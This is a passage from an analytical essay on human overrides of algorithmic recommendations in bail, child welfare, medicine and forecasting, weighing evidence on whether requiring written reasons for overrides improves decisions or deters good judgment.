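The 90% figure probably does not apply to doctors or caseworkers. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, from the same report that showed the scores. Hearings lasted under five minutes and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing, so she had little chance of finding out about a broken leg. A doctor who has examined the patient has much more information.

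### Managers and child-welfare screeners

Hiring managers meet the applicants, but they do not seem to have used this advantage well. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who did so more often made worse hires on average. Angelova and colleagues note that this suggests discretion made the decisions less accurate.

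Here, unlike at the bail court, a high override rate was a warning sign. But the finding is about averages, so managers could have been right about some of the people they hired against the test, as long as they were wrong about more of them. A manager may also have wanted something the firm did not, such as a colleague she liked.

The best evidence in favour of overriding comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. A software fault caused the county's screening tool to show some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they report that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score it showed was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

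The screeners' decisions changed once the county introduced the tool, so they had not simply ignored it. They seem to have used its scores while recognising many that made no sense. Meehl doubted that people could override so selectively. But a score counted as wrong in this study if it differed from what the tool should have shown, and the study does not establish whether the children were in danger. Faulty inputs may also produce stranger scores than a working model does, and strange scores are easier to spot.

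### How reviewers judge prescribing overrides

Doctors also depart from written guidelines, with mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. It found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the treatment guidelines, and that many doctors' choices were no better than random. But Finkelstein and others found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

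Most medical research on overriding software concerns prescribing alerts, the warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate varied widely within each type of alert.

| What the alert warned about | Overrides judged appropriate |
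|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Drug not on the hospital's or insurer's list | 57% to 83% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug unsuitable for an older patient | 14% to 57% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 12% to 88% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 0% to 84% |

These ranges come from the results that Poly and colleagues list study by study; their abstract gives different ranges for several types.

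In most of the studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses read the patients' charts and applied criteria based on guidelines, earlier research and their own experience. Two reviewers in the same study nearly always agreed, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance). So each team applied its own criteria consistently, but another team might have chosen different ones.

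*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) shows how much the judgment that an override is appropriate depends on the criteria. The study covered 496 overridden drug-interaction warnings in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. A panel first screened the overrides, mainly by looking at the two drugs, and counted an override as inappropriate if the combination carried a risk such as seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure. By this test, 68% of overrides were appropriate.

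The alert required doctors to give a reason for overriding it, which was often a promise to do something. A pharmacist then checked the charts of the approved cases to see whether the doctors had done what they promised. In 121 of these cases the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, but the chart showed monitoring in only 43. Overall, doctors took the appropriate action in 214 of the 338 approved cases. If an override counts as sound only when the doctor also followed through, the share of sound overrides falls from 68% to 43%.

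Another study in the review, by an overlapping team and covering outpatient prescribing in the same three years, judged only 12% of interaction overrides appropriate. Stricter criteria in that study are a likelier cause of the gap than sampling. Slight and colleagues had picked the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, which would probably have lowered their figure if it had any effect.

Sampling seems to explain the 0% in the table. It comes from an intensive care study that covered only doctors who had dismissed a warning as inaccurate, and apparently none of those who dismissed a drug interaction warning for that reason were right. Two other intensive care studies, which included overrides made for other reasons, found rates of 82% and 84%.

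Some of the variation also comes from differences in the alerts. Poly and colleagues cite a study in which only about a tenth of allergy alerts involved both a possibly life-threatening reaction and a definite match between the allergy and the drug. Others went off only because the drug was related to one the patient had reacted to. Doctors who override alerts like these will usually be right.

Reviewers' judgments are somewhat related to patient outcomes. One intensive care study in the review found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Hindsight may explain part of that gap, if reviewers judged an override more harshly when the chart showed that the patient had come to harm. Reviewers also see only what is in the chart, so a doctor's override may look careless if she knew something decisive and did not write it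 down.

### Why a high success rate may not show good judgment

These alert figures don't show whether doctors can tell good advice from bad. If 95% of a hospital's alerts are pointless, a doctor who dismisses every one without reading it will be right 95% of the time.

Even when a doctor reads the recommendations, the share of her overrides that are correct depends heavily on how often the tool is right. Suppose she declines 80% of bad recommendations and 20% of good ones, whichever tool she uses. If 900 of every 1,000 recommendations are bad, she declines 720 bad ones and 20 good ones, so 97% of her overrides are right. If 900 of every 1,000 are good, she declines 80 bad ones and 180 good ones, so only 31% are right.

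So professionals can be usually right when they override a crude alert and usually wrong when they override an accurate model. Other things being equal, burdens on overriding therefore make more sense for accurate tools. To measure the professional's own skill, a study has to look at responses to good and bad advice separately. The simplest way to study responses to bad advice is to show clinicians some and see what they do.

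### When clinicians get wrong advice from newer tools

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. CORA uses a language model to search guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and it cites what it finds.

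Doctors kept their original answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where they had been right and CORA was wrong, and switched in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they had been wrong and CORA was right. Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Excluding questions that both got wrong, doctors declined CORA's answer 92 times and were right 31 times, or about a third.

Doctors were far less likely to keep their own right answer when they thought CORA's citations supported its wrong one. They did so in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. They rated this support separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. The numbers are small, and the cause could run the other way, since a doctor who already finds an answer plausible may be more inclined to think its sources support it. Still, the result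 is worrying for anyone who hopes that showing sources will help doctors catch errors.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear images, found a similar success rate. Clinicians disagreed with the software's diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They kept their own diagnosis in 104 of those cases and were right in 33 (32%). When they accepted the software's diagnosis instead, they were right 96% of the time. Professors were right in 11 of their 26 refusals, while junior residents appear from the figures to have been right in only 8 of 48. Experience seems to help clinicians choose when to refuse, but even the professors would have been right more often if they had refused less.

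In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, a program listened and displayed possible diagnoses. When its leading suggestions were wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched one of them in about 56% of consultations and avoided the error in the other 44%.

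The software's advice does not account for the whole 56%. The program also ran in the background of the other consultations, where the doctors could not see it, and their first diagnosis still matched its wrong suggestions 39% of the time. Doctors and the software evidently make some of the same mistakes. The 17-point difference might be the effect of seeing the advice, but it was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the program, though the researchers have published their data.

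Other results differ widely. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average, but rejected only half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and others, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice.

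The worst results come from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and others, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Accurate tools produce long runs of good advice, which may leave professionals poorly prepared for bad advice.

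Clinicians also reject good advice from imaging tools. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the software agreed with it.

These experiments leave out much of what could make overriding worthwhile. The dermatologists had only the written question, the radiologists had only the images, and the Spanish doctor and program worked from the same conversation. None of these clinicians could have known an important fact that the software lacked, so the studies show how well people spot errors using the same information as the tool. Overrides could be considerably better on a ward, where a nurse may have watched a patient all night.

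### Old alerts and new models

Findings about prescribing alerts may not hold for trained models for several reasons, one of which is timing. A prescribing alert usually appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, and overriding it means carrying on with her plan. An imaging tool or a language model may give its answer before she has formed a view, which can then influence what she looks for. Chanda and colleagues had doctors commit to an answer first, which may have helped them resist this influence.

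Rule-based alerts also tend to go wrong in ways that doctors can learn. An alert that fires for every pair of interacting drugs will repeat any mistake it makes about a particular pair, so a doctor can learn to recognise it at once. The kidney disease alert in Boston even displayed its criteria. A trained model, however, may be right about nine similar patients and wrong about the tenth, with nothing on the screen to show which case is wrong.

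A language model can also support its answer with a fluent explanation that fits the patient and cites a textbook, whereas an alert gives a standard warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that such confident prose makes clinicians defer more, but found no study that tested this directly.

Finally, models improve quickly, which changes how often overriding them is right. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study saw answers that CORA generated with Llama-4 Scout. CORA was right on about seven in eight of the questions for which the researchers combined three doctors' ratings. With a stronger model, GPT-5, it got 93% right on a larger set of similar questions. If doctors were no better at spotting its mistakes, an even smaller share of their refusals would be correct. A hospital that replaces its model would therefore have to measure again how often its overrides are right.

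## What is the case against making people explain an override?

Professionals often override badly, but a duty to explain applies to their good overrides too. Critics say that a nurse with a sound hunch may be unable to justify it, and that writing explanations takes time away from patients. Their most serious argument is that people will follow a tool just to avoid having to explain an override. How serious it is depends on what other consequences an override can have, such as blame in court or a reprimand from a manager.

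### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can point to anything on the chart. If she must give a reason to override a reassuring score, she may type something vague or just accept the score.

Such hunches can be informative. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) studied children who saw a doctor in Flanders. After clinical assessment, doctors judged that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill, but six of these were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt that something was wrong in 46 of the 3,369 cases, including two of the six. The hunches were therefore usually false alarms, but children who prompted one were many times more likely to be seriously ill.

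The same study also weakens the objection, because the researchers could identify much of what prompted the hunches. Doctors had them more often when a child was drowsy or did not laugh, or when the parents said this illness was different from earlier ones. A doctor could type "mother says he has never been like this" in a few seconds. An institution could accept "I am worried and can't say why" as a reason, although nobody could use that answer to correct the tool.

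A hunch may also come from something the professional would be ashamed to write down. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the weaker judges became harsher after hearing an unrelated violent crime case. No judge would give the earlier case as her reason for detaining the next defendant, and she may not even have noticed its influence. The difficulty of putting a judgment into words is therefore a good argument for accepting brief and uncertain reasons, but a weak argument for not asking for reasons at all.

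### The time it takes

Giving a single reason takes little time. Doctors in the Boston trial overrode the kidney disease alert 742 times. If choosing a reason from the list took 15 seconds (an invented figure), the doctors spent about three hours in total across 15 practices. Typing for a minute per override would have taken them about 12 hours.

But that was only one alert. A doctor who overrides 40 alerts a day and spends a minute explaining each override loses 40 minutes, and many of those alerts may have been pointless. The burden depends mostly on how many overrides an institution makes people explain. A hospital could reasonably ask for a reason when a doctor declines a warning about a fatal allergy, but not when she declines a reminder about a cheaper brand.

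Doctors also have the least time to explain an override when their department is busiest. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and declining it takes a minute, a doctor with a full waiting room has an incentive to accept it whether or not it is right for the patient.

### A cost that falls only on those who decline

McLaughlin and Spiess show how a penalty of this kind can make decisions worse even when everyone wants the same outcome. In their example, a judge decides whether to release defendants, and a designer decides when the tool will recommend detention. Both want to avoid jailing people who would have behaved and releasing people who then miss court or commit a crime. But the judge also faces a private penalty if she releases someone against a recommendation to detain and the release turns out badly.

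The penalty may be an audit or a public outcry, but it may also be psychological. According to prospect theory, an influential account of decision-making, people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If the judge treats the recommendation as her starting point, a mistake she makes by departing from it will feel worse than the same mistake made by following it.

Suppose each kind of mistake does 10 units of harm. Without the penalty, the judge should release a defendant if the risk of misconduct is no more than 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. If a failed release against the tool's advice brings her a penalty of another 10 units, her limit drops to 10/(10 + 10 + 10), or about 33%. She will then jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 40%, even though her estimate already takes the tool's advice into account and the designer would have wanted him released.

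This wastes any information the judge has that the tool lacks. In an example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the judge sees one number between 0 and 1 and the tool uses another, with every value equally likely. The defendant will misbehave if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The tool recommends detention when its number is above one half, and the judge sees the recommendation but not the tool's number. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the error rates are as follows.

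| Who decides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| The judge, without the tool | 25% |
| The tool, without the judge | 25% |
| The judge, free to override | 12.5% |
| The judge, if she never overrides a recommendation to detain | 18.75% |

The judge and the tool do much better together than either does alone because each has half of the information. A judge who is afraid to override a recommendation to detain loses half of that improvement.

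McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never makes people follow a given tool less and never reduces the total harm. In some cases, giving a recommendation is worse than giving none. The damage tends to be greatest in uncertain cases. A judge who is sure of the right answer doesn't risk a mistake, so the penalty doesn't affect her.

A simpler calculation covers the burden of filling in a form. Suppose a correct override benefits the patient by B, a wrong one harms the patient by L, and overriding burdens the professional by c either way. If p is her confidence that the override is right, she will override only when pB > (1 − p)L + c, which means p > (L + c)/(B + L).

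If B and L are both 10 and c is 0, the doctor overrides whenever she is more than 50% sure that overriding is right. If c rises to 2, she has to be more than 60% sure, so a doctor who is 55% sure will now follow the tool. Overriding would have gained the patient 5.5 − 4.5 = 1 unit on average, but that is less than the doctor's burden of 2 units. All the cases between 50% and 60% become over-adherence, because the doctor follows the tool even though her own information favoured overriding it.

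This calculation also shows that the damage is limited. A professional gives up an override only if its expected benefit is smaller than c, so when c is small, the harm in each case is small too, although there may be many cases. The limit holds only if she judges her own chances correctly and cares about the patient as much as about herself. If she counts the patient's gains and losses at half their value, the same form raises her threshold to 70%.

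Filling in a form takes effort on every override, whereas the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model applies only to overrides that go wrong. A penalty of 5 units for wrong overrides would also raise the threshold from 50% to 60%, but it would never stop someone who was certain the override was right, as a form can. If B and L are only 1 unit each and the effort of the form is 2, the doctor will not override even when she is sure she is right. A reason requirement may therefore lead people to follow advice they can see is bad when little is at stake, while fear of blame has more effect in hard cases where much is at stake.

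### Kentucky's bail law

The best-known test of these ideas outside medicine comes from Kentucky. Its courts had long used a points system to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The version in use in 2011 had 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a past felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

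Within 24 hours of booking, a court officer described the case to a judge by telephone, and the judge decided on bail within minutes. Until June 2011 the officer could mention the risk level but didn't have to. Then a new law, House Bill 463, made the risk assessment a compulsory part of the decision and made release without posting money the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law set no default for high-risk defendants.

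Under Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), if a defendant poses a low risk, the court "shall order" release on unsecured bond or on the defendant's promise to return. If the risk is moderate, the court "shall release" the defendant on the same terms but must consider conditions such as electronic monitoring. These provisions depend on the risk the defendant poses and do not mention the tool's score, so a judge who thought the tool was wrong could decide that the defendant was more dangerous than his score suggested. A later version of the Kentucky Revised Statutes directs courts to consider the assessment along with other factors.

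Molyneaux (2024) says in *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* that judges had to give a reason for not following the recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that in practice a judge only had to say a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". The statute requires a written reason in a narrower situation. Normally, defendants who stay in jail because they can't pay bail earn a credit of $100 a day towards it, so someone with bail of $1,000 would go free after ten days. A court that refuses this credit because it finds the defendant dangerous or likely to flee must explain why in a written order. Another section of the same law, Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense for which conviction may result* (2011), requires a written order when a court refuses release in certain minor drug cases.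 Neither section requires a written reason for every departure from the general default.

Preston (2011) warned Kentucky's public defenders that courts might bend the new law to fit their existing practices, and urged them to appeal early and often.

Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The tool calculated risk the same way throughout, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to post money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. The share for high-risk defendants did not rise in the same way.

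Albright then compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points was almost as risky as one with 14, but only the first got the lenient recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, partly because judges heard the word "moderate" instead of "high". The difference, 6.2 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the recommendation.

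Some judges might not have heard the risk levels until the law made them compulsory. Albright estimates that judges used them in about 80% of cases before the law and adjusts for the rest, which gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 30% to 40%.

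A further check covered defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so they learned almost nothing from the label. Yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, which is hard to explain by better information.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face if a defendant they released committed a crime. "Some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature", Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*. Similarly, judges in New York routinely remarked in court that the law had forced them to release people.

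The results fit that theory, but there is a simpler explanation that also fits. Some judges may have released these defendants because the legislature had told them to by law, regardless of who would get the blame. Recommendations from a hospital's software don't have that authority. We also can't tell from the study what effect the duty to give a reason had, because it began at the same time as the default.

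### Why most judges still overrode the default

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied the same reform and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The median judge in Kentucky followed the default, release without money bail, for only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges followed it for more than 70%, while others almost never did.

This is consistent with Albright. The recommendation had a large effect compared with what judges did before, but the judges had been so strict that most of their decisions stayed the same.

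| Low- and moderate-risk defendants | Without the default | With the default |
|---|---|---|
| No money bail, all cases (Albright) | 31% | About 46% |
| No money bail, just below the high-risk cut-off (Albright) | About 23% to 24% | About 29% |
| Released before trial, with or without paying (Stevenson and Doleac) | 63% | 67% |

In the second row, 29% is the 16% rate just above the cut-off plus the 12.7-percentage-point gap, and the lower figure leaves out the estimated effect of the recommendation. So even with the default, judges overrode the recommendation for about seven in ten of these defendants. The legislature had set the default far from existing practice. It covered defendants rated low or moderate risk, who made up about 90% of all defendants. Albright calculates that a default matching what judges already did would have covered only those with fewer than 4 points.

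The figure in the last row of the table rose much less because many defendants who have to post money manage to pay and would have gone free anyway.

The reform's effect also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports Stevenson's finding that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they cover the period when the effect was strongest.

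Kentucky judges could override so often because it took only a few words on the phone, and because nobody could ever prove that a harmless defendant held on bail he couldn't pay would have come back to court. McKay describes a man in Fayette County who spent 83 days in jail because he couldn't pay $7,500. His case shows the harm that money bail can do, but not whether the judge had misjudged him.

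When the tool recommends caution, a judge who overrides it risks blame if the person released commits a crime. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Still, fear of blame doesn't always stop judges from overriding the tool. The bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied released 54% of the people it recommended detaining.

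Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a judge's career prospects matter more than the tool. Kentucky's circuit judges have to win elections, and voters are more likely to notice a released defendant who commits a crime than a harmless one who stays in jail. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after a reform that also included risk assessment. Governors appoint the judges there, and both governors of the time supported the reform. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the two states differ in other ways too.

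Some of the evidence from Kentucky supports asking for better reasons. Molyneaux reports that judges departed from the recommendation more often for moderate-risk black defendants than for moderate-risk white defendants. A reason such as "flight risk" would not show whether race had influenced the decision.

Kentucky is weak evidence that any duty to give a reason will make professionals defer to the tool, because its judges had a very light duty of this kind and most overrode the tool anyway. It is better evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, which is the central assumption of McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

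### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject advice

Doctors have a more personal reason to fear overriding an algorithm, since a patient may sue them. Researchers have tested how such lawsuits might turn out by giving ordinary people invented malpractice cases.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Accepting standard advice made the doctor look more reasonable than rejecting it, so following such advice could reduce her legal risk. Rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care brought no similar protection.

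In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 1,334 people a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and the patient had sued. The cases differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. Participants said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

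| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The same, but half of the AI's positive findings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Rejecting a correct warning therefore made the radiologist look considerably worse than making the same mistake without AI. This resembles the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which also falls on an override that turned out to be wrong. A radiologist who knew of these results might report a doubtful spot as a possible cancer to be safe, and the patient might then have an unnecessary biopsy.

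The last row suggests that a radiologist could defend herself by showing that the AI is often wrong. When participants learned this, far fewer blamed the radiologist for missing the brain bleed. The same information made less difference in the cancer case, and that difference could be due to chance.

Neither experiment tested whether a written reason would have helped, but the effect of the false-alarm rate suggests that a specific one might. A note such as "Bright area is a known artefact, unchanged since last year's scan" would show a jury that the radiologist looked at the warning and had grounds for rejecting it. If the software logs overrides automatically, the patient's lawyer may be able to prove that the radiologist saw the warning even if she wrote nothing, and she would then have no written reason to use in her defence.

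A poor reason could hurt a doctor in a lawsuit. Slight and colleagues found that doctors who override drug warnings often promise to monitor the patient but leave no sign in the chart that they did. A lawyer could use such a promise to argue that the doctor knew what care the patient needed and failed to provide it. A doctor who clicked "will review chart" just to close the box would face the same problem. A written reason is likely to protect a doctor who had a good one and acted on it, but to create legal risk for one who picked whatever was quickest.

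These experiments probably overstate how closely verdicts would follow such opinions. Participants read a short summary without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, and many malpractice cases settle before a verdict. But fear of a lawsuit can affect a doctor's decision even if a lawsuit is unlikely. A school therapist in one of Albright's examples wondered how anyone could let a person go once the software had labelled them high risk.

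### When employers want staff to follow the tool

An employer can discourage professionals from overriding an algorithm far more than any form would. The most detailed account of this concerns naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group that managed rehabilitation care for people in private Medicare plans. Its software, nH Predict, compared a patient with earlier ones and estimated how many days he would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre.

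Ross and Herman (2023) reported in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* that managers set a target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed it risked discipline or dismissal. The target effectively turned the software's prediction into a recommendation to end the stay on a certain date. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a worker's average, she could let one patient stay longer only by getting others out sooner.

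UnitedHealth denied using the tool to decide coverage. It said the predictions were a guide to inform providers and families about the care a patient might need, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, claiming that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against such denials. Very few patients appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases, so that figure is weak evidence about the other denials. The company said the lawsuit had no merit. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed, without ruling on whether they were true.

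Even if the company's account is correct, a target like this affects the staff who prepare cases and talk to nursing homes. They can know that their jobs depend on matching the software even though it doesn't make the final decision.

The evidence from hospitals is thinner. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Bannon, Wall Street Journal, 2023) cites a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in the patient's interest. Of those, 17% said they could override it freely, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. The union campaigns on this issue, and the nurses may sometimes have been mistaken in thinking the software was wrong, but they can reliably report whether they needed permission to override it.

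In workplaces like these, having to write a reason is a small part of the deviation cost. It could even help, because a nurse who has recorded why her patient needs another week can show that record to a manager who complains about her figures. But a manager could also use the recorded reasons to identify staff who keep resisting the target. The outcome depends on who can read the reasons and what they may do with them, so protection against retaliation matters even to someone who favours requiring reasons.

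### Asking for reasons for agreement too

Supporters of requiring reasons can answer the complaint about unequal burdens by asking everyone for a reason, whether they follow the tool or override it. In the simple calculation, the burden c would then apply to both choices and cancel out, and the professional's threshold would return to 50%.

Explaining every decision would take much more time than explaining only overrides. If professionals decline 100 out of 1,000 recommendations and each reason takes half a minute, explaining the overrides would take 50 minutes, while explaining every decision would take more than eight hours. An institution could probably justify that time for decisions to remove a child from home, but hardly for every drug alert.

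Requiring a reason for accepting the advice as well as for overriding it might not make the burdens equal in practice. A tool often displays grounds for its advice, which someone who agrees can copy, while someone who declines has to think of her own. The rule also doesn't address blame or targets. A radiologist who had to write a sentence either way would still look worse to a jury if she had rejected a correct warning.

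Another way to avoid the asymmetry is to require reasons based on how a decision affects someone, as California does when a health plan refuses care. Such a rule still favours approval over denial, but it doesn't favour following the tool's recommendation.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the tool instead. If people are too reluctant to override recommendations to detain, the tool should make fewer of them. It could also give no recommendation when its prediction is least certain. The professional would then have nothing to override in the cases where her own knowledge is likely to matter most. She would lose some information, but McLaughlin and Spiess show that the gain from freer judgment can outweigh this.

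### When deterrence is useful

The other reply is that a form is beneficial if it stops people from making bad overrides. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues would have done better to follow the algorithm, and dermatologists who declined a language model's answer were right only about a third of the time.

Whether it does so depends on which overrides it prevents. Having to fill in a form discourages people most when they are least confident, and confidence may have little to do with being right. Suppose a group of doctors are 55% sure of their overrides but are right only 35% of the time. With B and L at 10, each of these overrides does 3 units of harm on average, so a form that prevents them helps patients. If the doctors judge their own chances correctly, the same form does a little harm each time it prevents an override. Evidence that overrides do harm on average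 doesn't prove that a form would help, because the bad ones may come from confident people who will fill in the form anyway.

Preventing overrides can do harm even if most of them are wrong. It helps only when an override's chance of being right is below L/(B + L), where B is the benefit of a correct override and L is the loss from a wrong one. This threshold is 50% when B and L are equal, but far lower when missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. The Flemish doctors' hunches were right in only two of 46 cases, but acting on all of them would still have been worthwhile if missing a serious infection in a child is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm.

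## Does having to give a reason improve the decision?

Having to give a reason could improve decisions by making professionals think again and drop only the overrides they can't justify. But it could also just make overriding more trouble, in which case good overrides may disappear along with bad ones. In several randomised trials of reason requirements and similar prompts, most of the prompts changed what people did, but it is much less clear that having to give a reason caused the change.

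### Changing a forecast

The experiment closest to overriding a model comes from business forecasting. Companies use software to predict next month's sales from past sales, and a forecaster can change the prediction. She should change it if, for example, she knows about an upcoming promotion that the software has not taken into account. But forecasters also make many changes without such knowledge. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report excessive changes to statistical forecasts in four companies.

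An experiment by Goodwin (2000) tested three ways of getting people to use statistical forecasts better. The data followed regular patterns that foreseeable special events sometimes disturbed. One method kept the statistical forecast unless the participant explicitly asked to change it, another required the participant to record a reason for the change, and the third asked for an adjustment, such as "add 200", instead of a new forecast. Requiring an explicit request or a recorded reason made forecasts more accurate, while asking for an adjustment was less successful.

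Accuracy also improved when people had to request a change to a forecast but didn't have to explain it. So requiring a reason may have helped partly because it added an extra step. People who change too many forecasts will usually do better if something makes them change fewer, even if they think no harder about the changes they still make.

Goodwin's experiment has an advantage over most of the medical trials because it measured whether people ended up closer to the truth, not just whether they complied. But an unsure forecaster can adjust a figure slightly, while a doctor has to either prescribe a drug or not. A sales forecast also doesn't carry the risk of a lawsuit or a patient's death.

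### Antibiotics for colds

*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known medical test of requiring a reason, which covered 47 practices in Massachusetts and California. Viruses cause most respiratory infections in adults, and antibiotics don't work against viruses, but many doctors prescribe them anyway. The researchers suspected that most of these doctors knew the guidelines and that more teaching would therefore do little.

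The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), describes the prompt. If a doctor ordered an antibiotic for a patient with a diagnosis such as a cold, acute bronchitis or flu, an alert appeared with a short summary of the guideline. A doctor who still wanted to prescribe had to tick a box and type her reason, with no list of reasons to choose from. The alert warned her that the reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If she typed nothing, the software would enter "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the order, nothing went into the record.

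The doctor could always prescribe the antibiotic, but leaving the box blank would make her look careless to colleagues. The alert did not appear for patients whose records showed certain other illnesses, because the guidelines were less likely to apply to them. This excluded many of the cases in which a doctor would have had a good reason to prescribe.

The researchers expected the prompt to work because it showed doctors what the guideline recommended, exposed their choice to colleagues' judgment, and made prescribing take more effort than not prescribing. Only the exposure to colleagues depends much on having to give a reason. An alert that showed the guideline and required an extra click would have had the other two effects.

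The trial also tested two measures that did not require doctors to give a reason. One was an on-screen list of alternatives to antibiotics, such as cough medicines. The other was a regular email comparing the doctor's prescribing with that of the best tenth of her peers. Doctors outside that tenth got emails with the subject line "You are not a top performer." The researchers randomly assigned each practice none, some or all of the three measures. The table shows how often doctors prescribed antibiotics for infections that did not call for them.

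| | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
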